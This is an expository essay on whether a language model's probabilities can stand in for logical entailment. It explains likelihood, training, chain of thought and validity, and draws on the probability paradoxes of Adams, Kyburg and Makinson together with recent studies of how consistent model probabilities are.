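# Probability and Entailment in Language Models: Whether Likely Outputs Can Stand In for Reasoning

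## How a language model produces an answer, and what it means for a conclusion to follow

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these programs, and people ask them questions whose answers have to follow from a clause in a contract, the rules of a benefit scheme or the axioms of a mathematical theory. In logic, a conclusion follows from its premises when there is no case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. How probable the conclusion looks makes no difference. Can a system that picks words by probability do this kind of reasoning? And when its answers are right, is that because of probability or something else in the machine?

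Two short arguments show how far apart the two notions can lie. They come from Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, who put many such arguments to language models:

- All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats.
- No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines.

The first conclusion follows from its premises if canines exist, even though it is absurd. The second conclusion is true, but its premises give it no support.

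### Tokens, probabilities and choices

A language model works on tokens, which are fragments of text from a fixed vocabulary. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, in which a program repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols and replaces it with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, so the program replaces it with d to get dcddc, then replaces dc with e to get ede. Starting from about a hundred characters and a large collection of web text, the procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

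At each position the model outputs one probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these add up to 1. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. Treating each word as a token:

P(some dogs are cats) = P(some) × P(dogs | some) × P(are | some dogs) × P(cats | some dogs are)

The upright bar means "given". A complete text needs one more factor, the probability of a special token that marks the end. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) includes this factor because without it the numbers would not form a proper distribution over texts of every length. When a user's question comes first, every factor is also conditional on the question. The probability a model assigns to a piece of text, given the text before it, is that text's likelihood. It measures how strongly the model expects those words to come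 next, not the probability that what they state is true.

The system then uses these probabilities to choose each token. It can draw the token at random according to its probability, which is why the same question may get different answers. It can also draw from only the few most probable tokens, or take the most probable one every time, a method called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable answer, because the most probable first token may have less probable continuations. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability of at most 0.18, while B followed by its most probable continuation has probability 0.36.

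### What the training aims at

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which developers set by training. In the first and largest stage, a program goes through an enormous amount of ordinary text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) writes the objective as a sum, over every token in the training text, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Training looks for the parameters that maximize this sum. For example, if a phrase occurs a hundred times in the training text and "dogs" comes next in seventy of them, a model that had only this phrase to fit would do best by giving "dogs" a probability of 0.7. The calculation does not include whether the sentences are true or whether the preceding text supports them. A model trained only in this way is called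 a base model.

Base training could still teach a good deal about reasoning indirectly, because the training text includes proofs, textbooks and careful arguments, and in a careful argument "therefore" tends to precede a conclusion that does follow. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, think it teaches less than one might hope. Good textbooks also print wrong answers to explain the mistakes. A base model that continues an exam question with a wrong answer, and then explains why it is wrong, has still continued the text well.

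Chan and colleagues support this with an experiment on 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the prompts had a valid form: if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner; Ann had lunch; therefore. The other half changed the second premise to "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann's lunch, since Sam may have cooked anyway. There were 7,600 prompts of each kind. A crude rule about words fits both: write the name that has occurred only once, then copy the words that followed it earlier. The rule correctly gives "Sam made dinner" in the first case, but in the second it gives "Ann had lunch", which is a fallacy. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds as the rule predicts. The few that departed from it had mostly muddled the verbs or tenses rather than avoiding the fallacy. This is good evidence that a base model's continuation of a short, formulaic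 argument need not depend on whether the argument is valid. It is much weaker evidence about what a model can do when asked to judge an argument, and Chan and colleagues warn against applying findings on base models to models with further training.

That further training is called post-training, and nearly every model the public uses has had it. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the score. In preference tuning, human raters, or a model standing in for them, pick the response they prefer from two responses to the same instruction, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes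 the answers that passed more probable. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, contrasts the learned judge in preference tuning with the program that serves as the judge here, such as a unit test or an exact match with a known answer.

After post-training, the model still outputs a distribution over next tokens, and the system still picks from it. But the distribution no longer estimates how ordinary text would continue, because training has shifted it towards responses that people preferred or that a checking program accepted. A response may therefore be likely because training favoured correct ones. The claim that a post-trained model "only predicts probable text" is true in one sense, but it doesn't settle how closely probability matches correctness.

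### Writing before answering

Many models now write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. A user can often get one simply by asking the model to work step by step. The chain matters to the mechanism because every token already written becomes part of the text on which the next one depends. If q is the question, z a chain of thought and a the answer, then

P(a | q) = Σ P(z | q) × P(a | q, z),

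where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. The likelihood of an answer is thus an average over chains, and an answer that would be improbable straight after the question can be very probable after a suitable chain. "Some dogs are cats" is an odd thing to write. It is much less odd after "take any canine; by the first premise it is a cat; by the second it is a dog".

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the two usual training methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the likelihood of an expert's chain of thought and answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces any chain that ends in a correct answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek applied the second method to a base model and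 needed less supervised data because effective reasoning patterns emerged during training without being programmed in.

When the checking program checks only the final answer, a chain of reasoning with an invalid step earns the same reward as a proof if it reaches the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an argument is valid, a model can guess correctly half the time. Over many varied problems, bad steps tend to reduce reward because they lead to wrong answers more often than good ones do. This pushes the model towards reliable methods but doesn't guarantee that any particular step is valid.

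### Entailment

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every case in which all the premises are true. An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes two mathematical ways to make entailment precise, by surveying cases or by constructing proofs.

To set up a case, a logician chooses a collection of things and decides which of them each descriptive word applies to. "All", "no" and "some" keep their meanings, while "dog", "cat" and "canine" can apply to anything. (Logicians call such a case a model, but "case" avoids confusion with language models.) In every case where the premises of the first canine argument are true, everything in the canine group is also in the cat and dog groups, whatever the three groups contain. If the canine group has at least one member, that member is both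 a dog and a cat, so the conclusion is true.

A single counterexample is enough to show that the second argument is invalid. If "canine" applied to sparrows and the other words kept their meanings, the premises would be "No dogs are cats" and "No sparrows are cats", which are both true, but the conclusion would be "Some dogs are sparrows", which is false. An argument of this form can therefore lead from true premises to a false conclusion, which makes it invalid even though the conclusion is true in the original wording.

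The conclusion follows only if canines exist. If there were none, "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs" would both count as true, because no canine would fail to be a cat or a dog. But the conclusion could be false, because dogs and cats could still be entirely separate. Bertolazzi and colleagues assume, as traditional logic does, that every term in their arguments applies to at least one thing. On that assumption, 27 of the 64 possible pairs of premises in a syllogism (a two-premise argument of this type) have at least one valid conclusion and 37 have none.

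A derivation reaches the same verdict without surveying any cases. It proceeds by small steps, each of which a stated rule permits:

1. All canines are cats. (premise)
2. All canines are dogs. (premise)
3. Some particular thing, call it Rex, is a canine. (by the assumption that canines exist)
4. Rex is a cat. (from 1 and 3)
5. Rex is a dog. (from 2 and 3)
6. Rex is a dog and a cat. (from 4 and 5)
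7. Some dogs are cats. (from 6, since Rex is one)

You can check this list without knowing anything about animals. The rules depend only on the form of the sentences, so a machine can apply them.

The rules of a formal logic apply only to the form of sentences, but two theorems, soundness and completeness, connect them to what is true in every case. A system of rules is sound if every argument it can derive is valid, so that no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion. It is complete if it can derive every valid argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves both for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if", and concludes that "all and only valid arguments are derivable". A derivation of seven lines can therefore show that an argument holds in infinitely many cases, which nobody could check one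 by one. Failing to find a derivation doesn't settle whether the argument is valid; showing that it is invalid requires a counterexample.

### Validity, truth and plausibility

A valid argument can have false premises, because validity depends on how the premises and conclusion are related. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Philosophers call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. This use of "sound" applies to single arguments and is different from the soundness of a system of rules. An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true. All popes live in the Vatican, and John Paul II lived there, but it does not follow that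 he was a pope, since a gardener might live there too.

Plausibility is how believable a statement is in the light of what people know about the world. It belongs to single statements, whereas validity belongs to whole arguments, and the two can combine in every way. Bertolazzi and colleagues simplify plausibility to a yes-or-no matter, counting a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the actual world, and give an example of each combination:

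| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? | Conclusion plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs | Some dogs are canines | Yes | Yes |
| All canines are cats; all canines are dogs | Some dogs are cats | Yes | No |
| No dogs are cats; no canines are cats | Some dogs are canines | No | Yes |
| All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines | No dogs are canines | No | No |

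The top two arguments have the same form, so either both are valid or neither is, even though one concludes with a truism and the other with nonsense. "Some dogs are canines" is the conclusion of two arguments, but only one has premises that entail it, so we can't tell whether an argument is valid by looking only at its conclusion.

One statement can also support another more loosely. If all swans observed so far have been white and Smoothy is a swan, it is reasonable to expect that Smoothy is white, though Smoothy may be black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such arguments as inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion more likely but do not guarantee it.

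Research on language software has long used "entailment" for something closer to the inductive relation. PASCAL, a European research network, ran a competition in which programs had to decide whether one short text could be inferred from another. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers Dagan, Glickman and Magnini define the relation by what people would typically infer, given ordinary background knowledge, and tell annotators to accept inferences that are very probable but not certain. One of their examples concerns a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. They mark the inference that he died in 1993 as true, while noting that he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994. A later round, *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, includes probability in the definition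 itself, which requires that a human reader would infer that the second text is "most likely true".

This is textual entailment, and it suits search engines and summarising software, where inferences like the one about the cardinal's wounds are good enough. It can differ from logical entailment, as it does for the canine arguments. A typical reader told that all canines are cats is unlikely to conclude that some dogs are probably cats, though the premises entail that some dogs are cats. The same reader would accept that some dogs are canines whatever the premises were. A high score on a textual entailment benchmark is therefore some evidence that a model reads well, but much weaker evidence that it can reason deductively.

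### Two rankings of the same conclusions

Both conclusions about dogs begin with "some dogs are". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives those three words a likelihood of 0.2 after either pair of premises. It then gives "cats" a probability of 0.05 after the first pair and "canines" a probability of 0.3 after the second. The likelihoods of the two conclusions are therefore 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The second conclusion is six times as likely as the first, but only the first follows from its premises.

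A real model need not produce such numbers. Statements that dogs are cats are rare in ordinary text, which lowers the first figure, but words also tend to recur soon after they appear, and both pairs of premises contain "cats" and "canines". A model might well rank the conclusions as a logician would, but that agreement would come from its training, since the definition of likelihood doesn't require it.

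It also matters which text the model is assigning a probability to. Bertolazzi and colleagues showed their models the whole argument, including the conclusion, and asked for the verdict "valid" or "invalid", rather than asking them to complete the argument. A model could give a very low probability to writing "some dogs are cats" and still give a probability close to 1 to "valid" as the verdict on an argument that ends with that sentence.

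## Whether high probability can do the work of entailment

High probability cannot in principle substitute for entailment, even when the probability is perfectly accurate, but in practice it is often enough, and simple arithmetic shows when. It matters which probability is meant, because a language model directly supplies only one of the possible kinds.

### The text, the proposition and the entailment

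Given the premises that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, a language model might assign a likelihood of 0.01 to "some dogs are cats" as the next sentence. Anyone who knows about animals would put the probability that some dogs are cats at about 0. But anyone who has followed the seven-line derivation and grants that canines exist would put the probability that the premises entail the sentence at 1.

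The likelihood a language model assigns to a sentence depends on its wording. "Some dogs are cats" and "there are dogs that are cats" express the same proposition, but the model divides its probability between them. The probability of the proposition should change only with the evidence. Entailment depends on neither wording nor evidence, since the premises either entail the conclusion or don't. A probability between 0 and 1 for an entailment can only describe the uncertainty of someone who hasn't finished working it out. For example, a person who wonders whether the axioms of arithmetic entail that 1,009 is prime might reasonably start at 0.8, then move to 1 after finding that none of the eleven primes up to 31 divides it.

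The closest thing to entailment in probability theory is the conditional probability of the conclusion B given the premises A. It is written P(B | A) and equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). It is still a probability of the proposition B, assuming A.

### What a model's probabilities measure

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One person wants to know how people would write about a toss, another wants the best guess at the result, and a third wants the coin's bias. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, argue that these people need three different distributions:

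- The completion distribution describes how text tends to continue. It may favour "heads" by more than 60%, because people write "heads" more often than coins produce it.
- The response distribution describes what a good answerer would reply. Heads is the better guess on every toss, so an ideal guesser replies "heads" with probability 1.
- The event distribution describes the world, and gives heads 0.6.

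Base training targets the completion distribution, and post-training targets the response distribution. Neither directly targets the event distribution, which can differ greatly from both. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. They also point out that if a model answered questions about the shape of the Earth in proportion to what Americans believe, it would say the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten.

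The likelihood of an answer need not match the model's confidence in it. If training rewards correct answers, the best policy is to give the leading candidate every time, even when it has only a 60% chance of being right. Wagner and Abend criticise a series of studies for treating likelihood as confidence. Their argument concerns what ideal training would produce, and real models fall short of that, but it applies directly to logic questions. When a model replies "valid" with a likelihood of 0.99, "valid" may still be only the better of two guesses.

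*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) tests models on the same problems as multiple-choice questions and as texts to complete. In one case, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was given the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards, and the share of staff who work in those wards. Asked for the probability that a worker called Sam has anxiety, the model chose the correct option, 11%, with a likelihood of 99.96%. When it continued a conversation about which condition Sam was most likely to have, it first named anxiety, then calculated overall rates of 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, which contradicted its first answer.

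Wagner and Abend consider some mismatches of this kind harmless. A model completing "the sum of two dice is equal to" should give 7 a probability of one in six, but a model asked for its best guess should always answer 7. This explanation doesn't apply to the answer about Sam, because burnout is both the most probable condition and the best guess. Mondal and colleagues found similar mismatches across other models and scenarios, and irrelevant earlier events often shifted the probabilities. So even where a model can calculate the right number, the probabilities it uses to generate text may not match it.

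### Whether stated probabilities obey the laws of probability

The obvious remedy is to ask the model to write down a probability. Wagner and Abend consider this the only common method that aims at the event distribution. But the numbers in a reply are probabilities only if they are consistent with one another. For example, an event can't be more probable than another event it entails, so a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with reviewers than to score at least 90%.

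Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this law and two others on questions about future events. The other two were that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to 1, and that equivalent descriptions get the same probability. Someone whose probabilities break such laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a person who gives A a probability of 0.6 and its only alternative B a probability of 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1. When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, they could build Dutch books against the answers in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked the questions within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for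 Google's Gemma 4 31B. These models could evidently apply the laws when the chat contained their earlier answers.

Another test uses the law of total probability. If a news source is careful with probability 0.7, and a claim is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless, then the claim must have a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models short records, such as a source's history of accurate reports, and asked for the overall probability and its components in separate calls. On average, the overall probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were within 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points of the values implied by their components. Others did much worse when the records used words like "usually" instead of numbers and the claim had several linked parts. In those cases, the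 average gap was equivalent to roughly 15 percentage points near the middle of the scale for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19 for Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models were close to consistent when the prompt stated every number in a simple problem.

Models seem to be less consistent when they have to estimate from memory. In a similar test on populations of people, *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (July 2026) splits a population into smaller and smaller groups, asks a model for an estimate about each group and combines the answers. Frontier models widely broke the law of total probability. In an in-depth study of prompts that describe a kind of person, totals rebuilt from the smaller groups were often closer to human data than the model's direct estimate for the whole population, so the direct estimate left out relevant information that the model could supply about the groups. *Same Place, Different Answer*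 (2026) reports the same kind of failure for numbers of residents. When GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates for the parts of a census area were added up, the total differed from its estimate for the whole by a median of 12%, while random variation would explain at most 5 or 6%. The same model did best on Potash's questions, where the evidence was in the prompt.

Probabilities can be consistent and still wrong, as when someone is sure of a falsehood and of everything that follows from it. Inconsistency is still a useful warning of error, because in every model Potash tested, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

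Some evidence also suggests that models use the scale too coarsely. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 210 inferences that are likely or unlikely but not entailed, such as the inference from an accident on the highway to worse traffic. People used the whole range from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models mostly gave ratings similar to people's for the very likely and very unlikely inferences, but they seldom gave ratings near the middle. A model may therefore give a 90 to an inference that people would consider uncertain, and a reader who treats that 90 as nearly conclusive could be misled.

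Better training and longer reasoning may well remove many of these faults. Filbry and colleagues found that models that updated their probabilities badly when answering immediately came close to the exact result on simple problems when they could reason first. But would a high probability establish entailment even if a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent and accurate?

### Why one high value doesn't establish entailment

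Consider a language with a finite number of basic sentences, which "and", "or" and "not" combine into longer ones. A case settles whether each basic sentence is true or false, so ten basic sentences give 1,024 cases. A probability function divides a total of 1 among the cases, and the probability of any sentence is the sum over the cases in which it is true. Let A be the premises joined by "and", and assume that A is satisfiable, meaning true in at least one case. Then:

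A entails B exactly when P(B | A) = 1 for every probability function P with P(A) > 0.

The proof takes two lines:

1. If A entails B, then "A and B" is true in the same cases as A, so P(A and B) = P(A) and P(B | A) = 1.
2. If A does not entail B, some case makes A true and B false, and the function that puts all its probability on that case has P(A) = 1 and P(B | A) = 0.

A entails B only if P(B | A) is 1 under every way of dividing probability among the cases that gives A a nonzero probability. A high value of P(B | A) under one division doesn't establish this. Suppose probability is spread evenly over the 1,024 cases, A is true in 1,000 of them, and B is false in just one of those 1,000. Then P(B | A) is 0.999, but the argument from A to B is invalid because that one case is a counterexample. If a different division gave the counterexample zero probability, P(B | A) would be 1 and the argument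 would still be invalid.

A probability of exactly 1 does establish entailment if the function gives every case some positive probability, however small, because any counterexample would bring the value below 1. But using this test requires distinguishing 1 from 0.999999, and the only way to do that is to rule out counterexamples, which is the reasoning the probability was supposed to replace.

A conditional probability can be high even when the premise has nothing to do with the conclusion. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) give the example "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working," which has a high conditional probability simply because televisions usually work. They asked four older models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, to rate 144 conditional sentences. In all four, ratings rose with the conditional probability, and most also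 gave higher ratings when the first half supported the second, though less consistently than people did. These ratings measure how acceptable a sentence sounds, so they are weak evidence about how the models treat formal arguments. Even a rating that takes relevance into account can't serve as a test of entailment, because a premise can support a conclusion without entailing it. Sunbathing makes it more likely that someone with sensitive skin will burn, for example, but they may not.

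### How doubt about premises reaches the conclusion

Entailment is also useful to people who are never certain of their premises. Define a statement's uncertainty as 1 minus its probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, a result associated with the philosophers Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams. It holds because if the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false too, and the probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

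If a valid argument has two premises, each with a probability of 0.99, its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.98. With 20 such premises, the lower bound falls to 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80. With 100, the uncertainties add up to 1 and the lower bound is 0.

The bound can't be improved without further information. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), state a partial converse. If the argument needs every one of its premises, some probability function makes the conclusion exactly as uncertain as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or certainly false if the sum is more than 1. The worst case arises when the premises are false in different situations. Imagine 100 premises and 100 equally probable situations, with a different premise false in each. Every premise has a probability of 0.99, but they are never all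 true together.

People more often assume that errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that 100 premises at 0.99 are all true is then 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If the errors always occurred together, it would be 0.99. The individual probabilities alone allow any value from 0 to 0.99, so the figure of 0.37 depends on an assumption about how the errors are related. Adams and Levine regard that assumption as inductive, since logic alone doesn't supply it. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but gives good reason to believe its conclusion only because of such an assumption.

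The same arithmetic applies to a long chain of reasoning whose steps are each probably correct. If each of 100 steps has a 0.99 chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were, the chance that they are all right is again 0.37, and here the steps needn't be independent. To reach 0.99 for the whole chain, each step needs a probability of about 0.9999. The arithmetic also applies to scores from a learned verifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that a step is correct. A wrong step doesn't always produce a wrong answer, so the answer may be right more often than the reasoning is, but in those cases the reasoning doesn't support the answer.

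| Number of premises or steps, each at 0.99 | Guaranteed probability that all are correct | Probability if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |

Much everyday reasoning is reliable despite uncertain premises because it has more premises than it needs. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. The reports together entail that exactly 629 of the people are Democrats, but that conclusion needs every report to be true, and if each has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion's probability could be as low as zero. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer, because it can only be false if at least 30 of the 629 reports are false. The expected number of false reports among the 629 is 6.29, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.29 ÷ 30, or about 0.21, whether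 or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance is less than one in a billion.

### Conjunction: the lottery and the preface

If premises entail each of two conclusions, they entail both together, but two conclusions can each be highly probable without their conjunction being highly probable. The philosopher Henry Kyburg made this point in 1961 with what is now called the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts every claim with a probability of at least 0.999 will therefore accept, of each ticket, that it will lose. If they also accept the conjunction of those claims, they must accept that all the tickets will lose, which is false because one ticket wins. The same problem arises for any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

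The example also shows that a conjunction can be as uncertain as the uncertainty sum allows. Each of the 1,000 premises has an uncertainty of 0.001, so the sum is 1, and their conjunction has an uncertainty of 1. Kyburg concluded that it can be reasonable to accept several statements without accepting their conjunction.

In a lottery, the statements jointly contradict what everyone knows about the draw. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes a more ordinary case of the same problem. An author believes each statement in a book after checking it carefully. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, and writes in the preface, that this one contains some. Each belief is reasonable, but they can't all be true. If the book makes 300 statements, each independently true with probability 0.99, the probability that it has no mistakes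 is about 0.05, so the author is right to expect some.

Makinson's tentative answer is to distinguish between a set of reasonable beliefs and a reasonable set of beliefs. Each of the author's beliefs can be reasonable even though the collection isn't. He admits that this is unwelcome, because the author would have to change some beliefs to make the collection reasonable, and nothing indicates which ones. In the later *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson treats it as possible to hold inconsistent beliefs rationally and partly readmits conjunction as a "lossy" rule. This fits the arithmetic above, since a reasoner may combine uncertain statements but should account for the loss of probability each time.

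A long answer from a language model is like the book in the preface paradox. A reader who checks any one sentence will nearly always find it correct, but can still reasonably doubt that the whole answer is correct.

### Chaining, added premises and contraposition

Other familiar rules fail even with one or two premises. In Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, the examples concern an election between Brown and Smith:

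- If Brown wins, Smith will retire. If Smith dies before polling day, Brown will win. So if Smith dies before polling day, he will retire.
- If Brown wins, Smith will retire. So if Brown wins after Smith has died, Smith will retire.

Most people would accept the premises and reject the conclusions. Adams's explanation turns on how someone would bet. A bet on "if A, then B" is off if A turns out false, so it is a good bet when "A and B" is much more probable than "A and not B". That amounts to a high P(B | A). The following invented numbers make the premises good bets and the conclusions hopeless:

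| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Smith lives, Brown wins, Smith retires | 0.49 |
| Smith lives, Brown loses, Smith stays in politics | 0.50 |
| Smith dies, Brown wins, Smith never retires | 0.01 |

The probability that Brown wins is 0.50, and the probability that Brown wins and Smith retires is 0.49, so the probability that Smith retires if Brown wins is 0.49 ÷ 0.50 = 0.98. The probability that Brown wins if Smith dies is 1. But the probability that Smith retires if Smith dies is 0, and it is still 0 if Brown wins as well. High conditional probabilities therefore need not chain, and adding a premise can lower one from 0.98 to 0. With entailment, if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, and a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

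The inference fails because the rule about retirement holds in most cases where Brown wins, but in none where he wins because Smith died. The inference would be safe if the rule held with high probability given both Brown's victory and Smith's death. Anyone reasoning from high probabilities therefore has to take account of everything known so far at each step, whereas someone who has proved a lemma can use it without remembering the proof.

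Contraposition turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". Suppose it rains on 100 days out of 1,000, and heavily on 5 of those. Then "if it rains, it will not rain heavily" has probability 0.95, but its contrapositive, "if it rains heavily, it will not rain", has probability 0. In the later book *The Logic of Conditionals*, Adams includes contraposition among the forms that fail the probability criterion, although logicians had not doubted them.

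Chaining can fail here even though textbook logic counts it as valid. The textbook treats "if A, then B" as the claim that A is not true without B. On that reading, "if Smith dies, Smith will retire" has a probability of 0.99 because Smith will probably live. The uncertainty sum holds for such claims, but a probability of 0.99 obtained this way gives no reason to expect Smith to retire if he dies. Adams and Levine therefore exclude ordinary conditionals from their theorem.

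The same gap appears in recent work on language models. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) defines the "entailment probability" of a prompt and a response as 1 minus the probability that the prompt is true and the response false. By that definition, the entailment probability from Smith's death to Smith's retirement would also be 0.99. The formula gives the probability of a textbook conditional, which differs from both the conditional probability of the response given the prompt and the probability that the prompt entails the response.

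Instead of calculating this quantity, Wu and colleagues measure how much a model's answers change when an irrelevant sentence precedes the question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to a palace. If the question entails an answer, an extra sentence can't change that, so stability is a reasonable thing to look for. Across 16 models, stable answers were more often correct. On a set of arithmetic problems, a correct answer scored higher for stability than an incorrect one 92% of the time, compared with 86% for a simpler measure based on repeating the same question. On high-school statistics, the figure for stability was only 60%, where chance would give 50%. A wrong answer can also be stable if the model makes the same mistake every time.

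### When high probability is good enough

Adams noticed that the fallacies he identified are common in everyday speech and hard to find in mathematics. He attributes this to mathematicians asserting a conditional only when it is certain, which makes the textbook rules safe. Elsewhere people accept less than certainty, usually without harm, and the results above indicate what conditions this requires.

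A high probability can stand in for entailment only if it is the probability of the conclusion given all the relevant information, and has proved accurate on similar cases. The likelihood of a sentence doesn't meet these conditions by itself, but a record showing that a model is right 99% of the time when it gives a certain kind of answer does, as long as the new case resembles the old ones. If a claims office has tested a model only on ordinary claims, the results are weak evidence of how it will handle a claim with an unusual exemption.

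The reasoning must also have few enough steps for its error rate, or be able to tolerate some mistakes. To guarantee a conclusion a probability of at least 0.95 from 20 equally probable premises, each premise needs a probability of 0.9975. A conclusion like "at least 600 are Democrats" can tolerate several errors, as can an answer supported by separate lines of evidence. Anyone who uses the conclusion later should keep track of its probability, because treating it as certain leaves its chance of error out of whatever is inferred from it.

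Whether a high probability is enough also depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose acting on a correct conclusion gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses L. At a probability of 0.99, acting is worthwhile on average as long as L is below 99. That probability is high enough for sorting e-mail or suggesting a route, but often not for choosing a drug dose.

Finally, nobody should be choosing cases to make the answer fail. An error rate of 1% is an average over the cases that happen to come up, so it offers no protection against an attacker or an opposing lawyer who looks for the exceptions. In mathematics, a single exception disproves a general claim. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

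## What would count as drawing an entailment inside a neural network

A claims office can measure how often a model's conclusions are right without learning how the model reached them. The difference is easiest to see in an argument made of invented words, where knowledge of the world can't help:

If the dax is blick, the wug is torp. The dax is blick. So the wug is torp.

This argument has the form of modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if A, then B" and A to B. A language model that replies "valid" may have applied the rule, matched a pattern of words or guessed. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what it would take for the model to have drawn the conclusion from the premises. Their answers fall roughly into four standards, from weakest to strongest:

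1. The verdict standard: the system gives the right answers.
2. The form standard: its answers depend on the form of the argument and stay right when the words are new.
3. The mechanism standard: states inside the system stand for the premises and their structure, and changing those states changes the conclusion as the rule requires.
4. The taking standard: the system draws the conclusion because it takes the premises to support it.

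### Right verdicts and the look-up table

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, defends something close to the verdict standard. He says a system succeeds at general inference if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences on many of the subjects people reason about, and does more than repeat memorised text. It only has to make inferences "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out", and he leaves aside whether it has beliefs or intentions.

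Rothschild argues that language models succeed by this measure. People constantly ask them new questions, and no body of training text could contain every question followed by its answer. Fluency alone doesn't explain the results either. A program that had mastered only grammar and topic might answer "Why do American states have different birds as mascots?" with "Birds build nests in many states." Language models usually give a relevant answer. Rothschild credits language itself with much of this success. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while 15 seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of which record irrelevant detail. He thinks this compression makes prediction manageable and explains why only systems trained extensively on language reason well across so many subjects.

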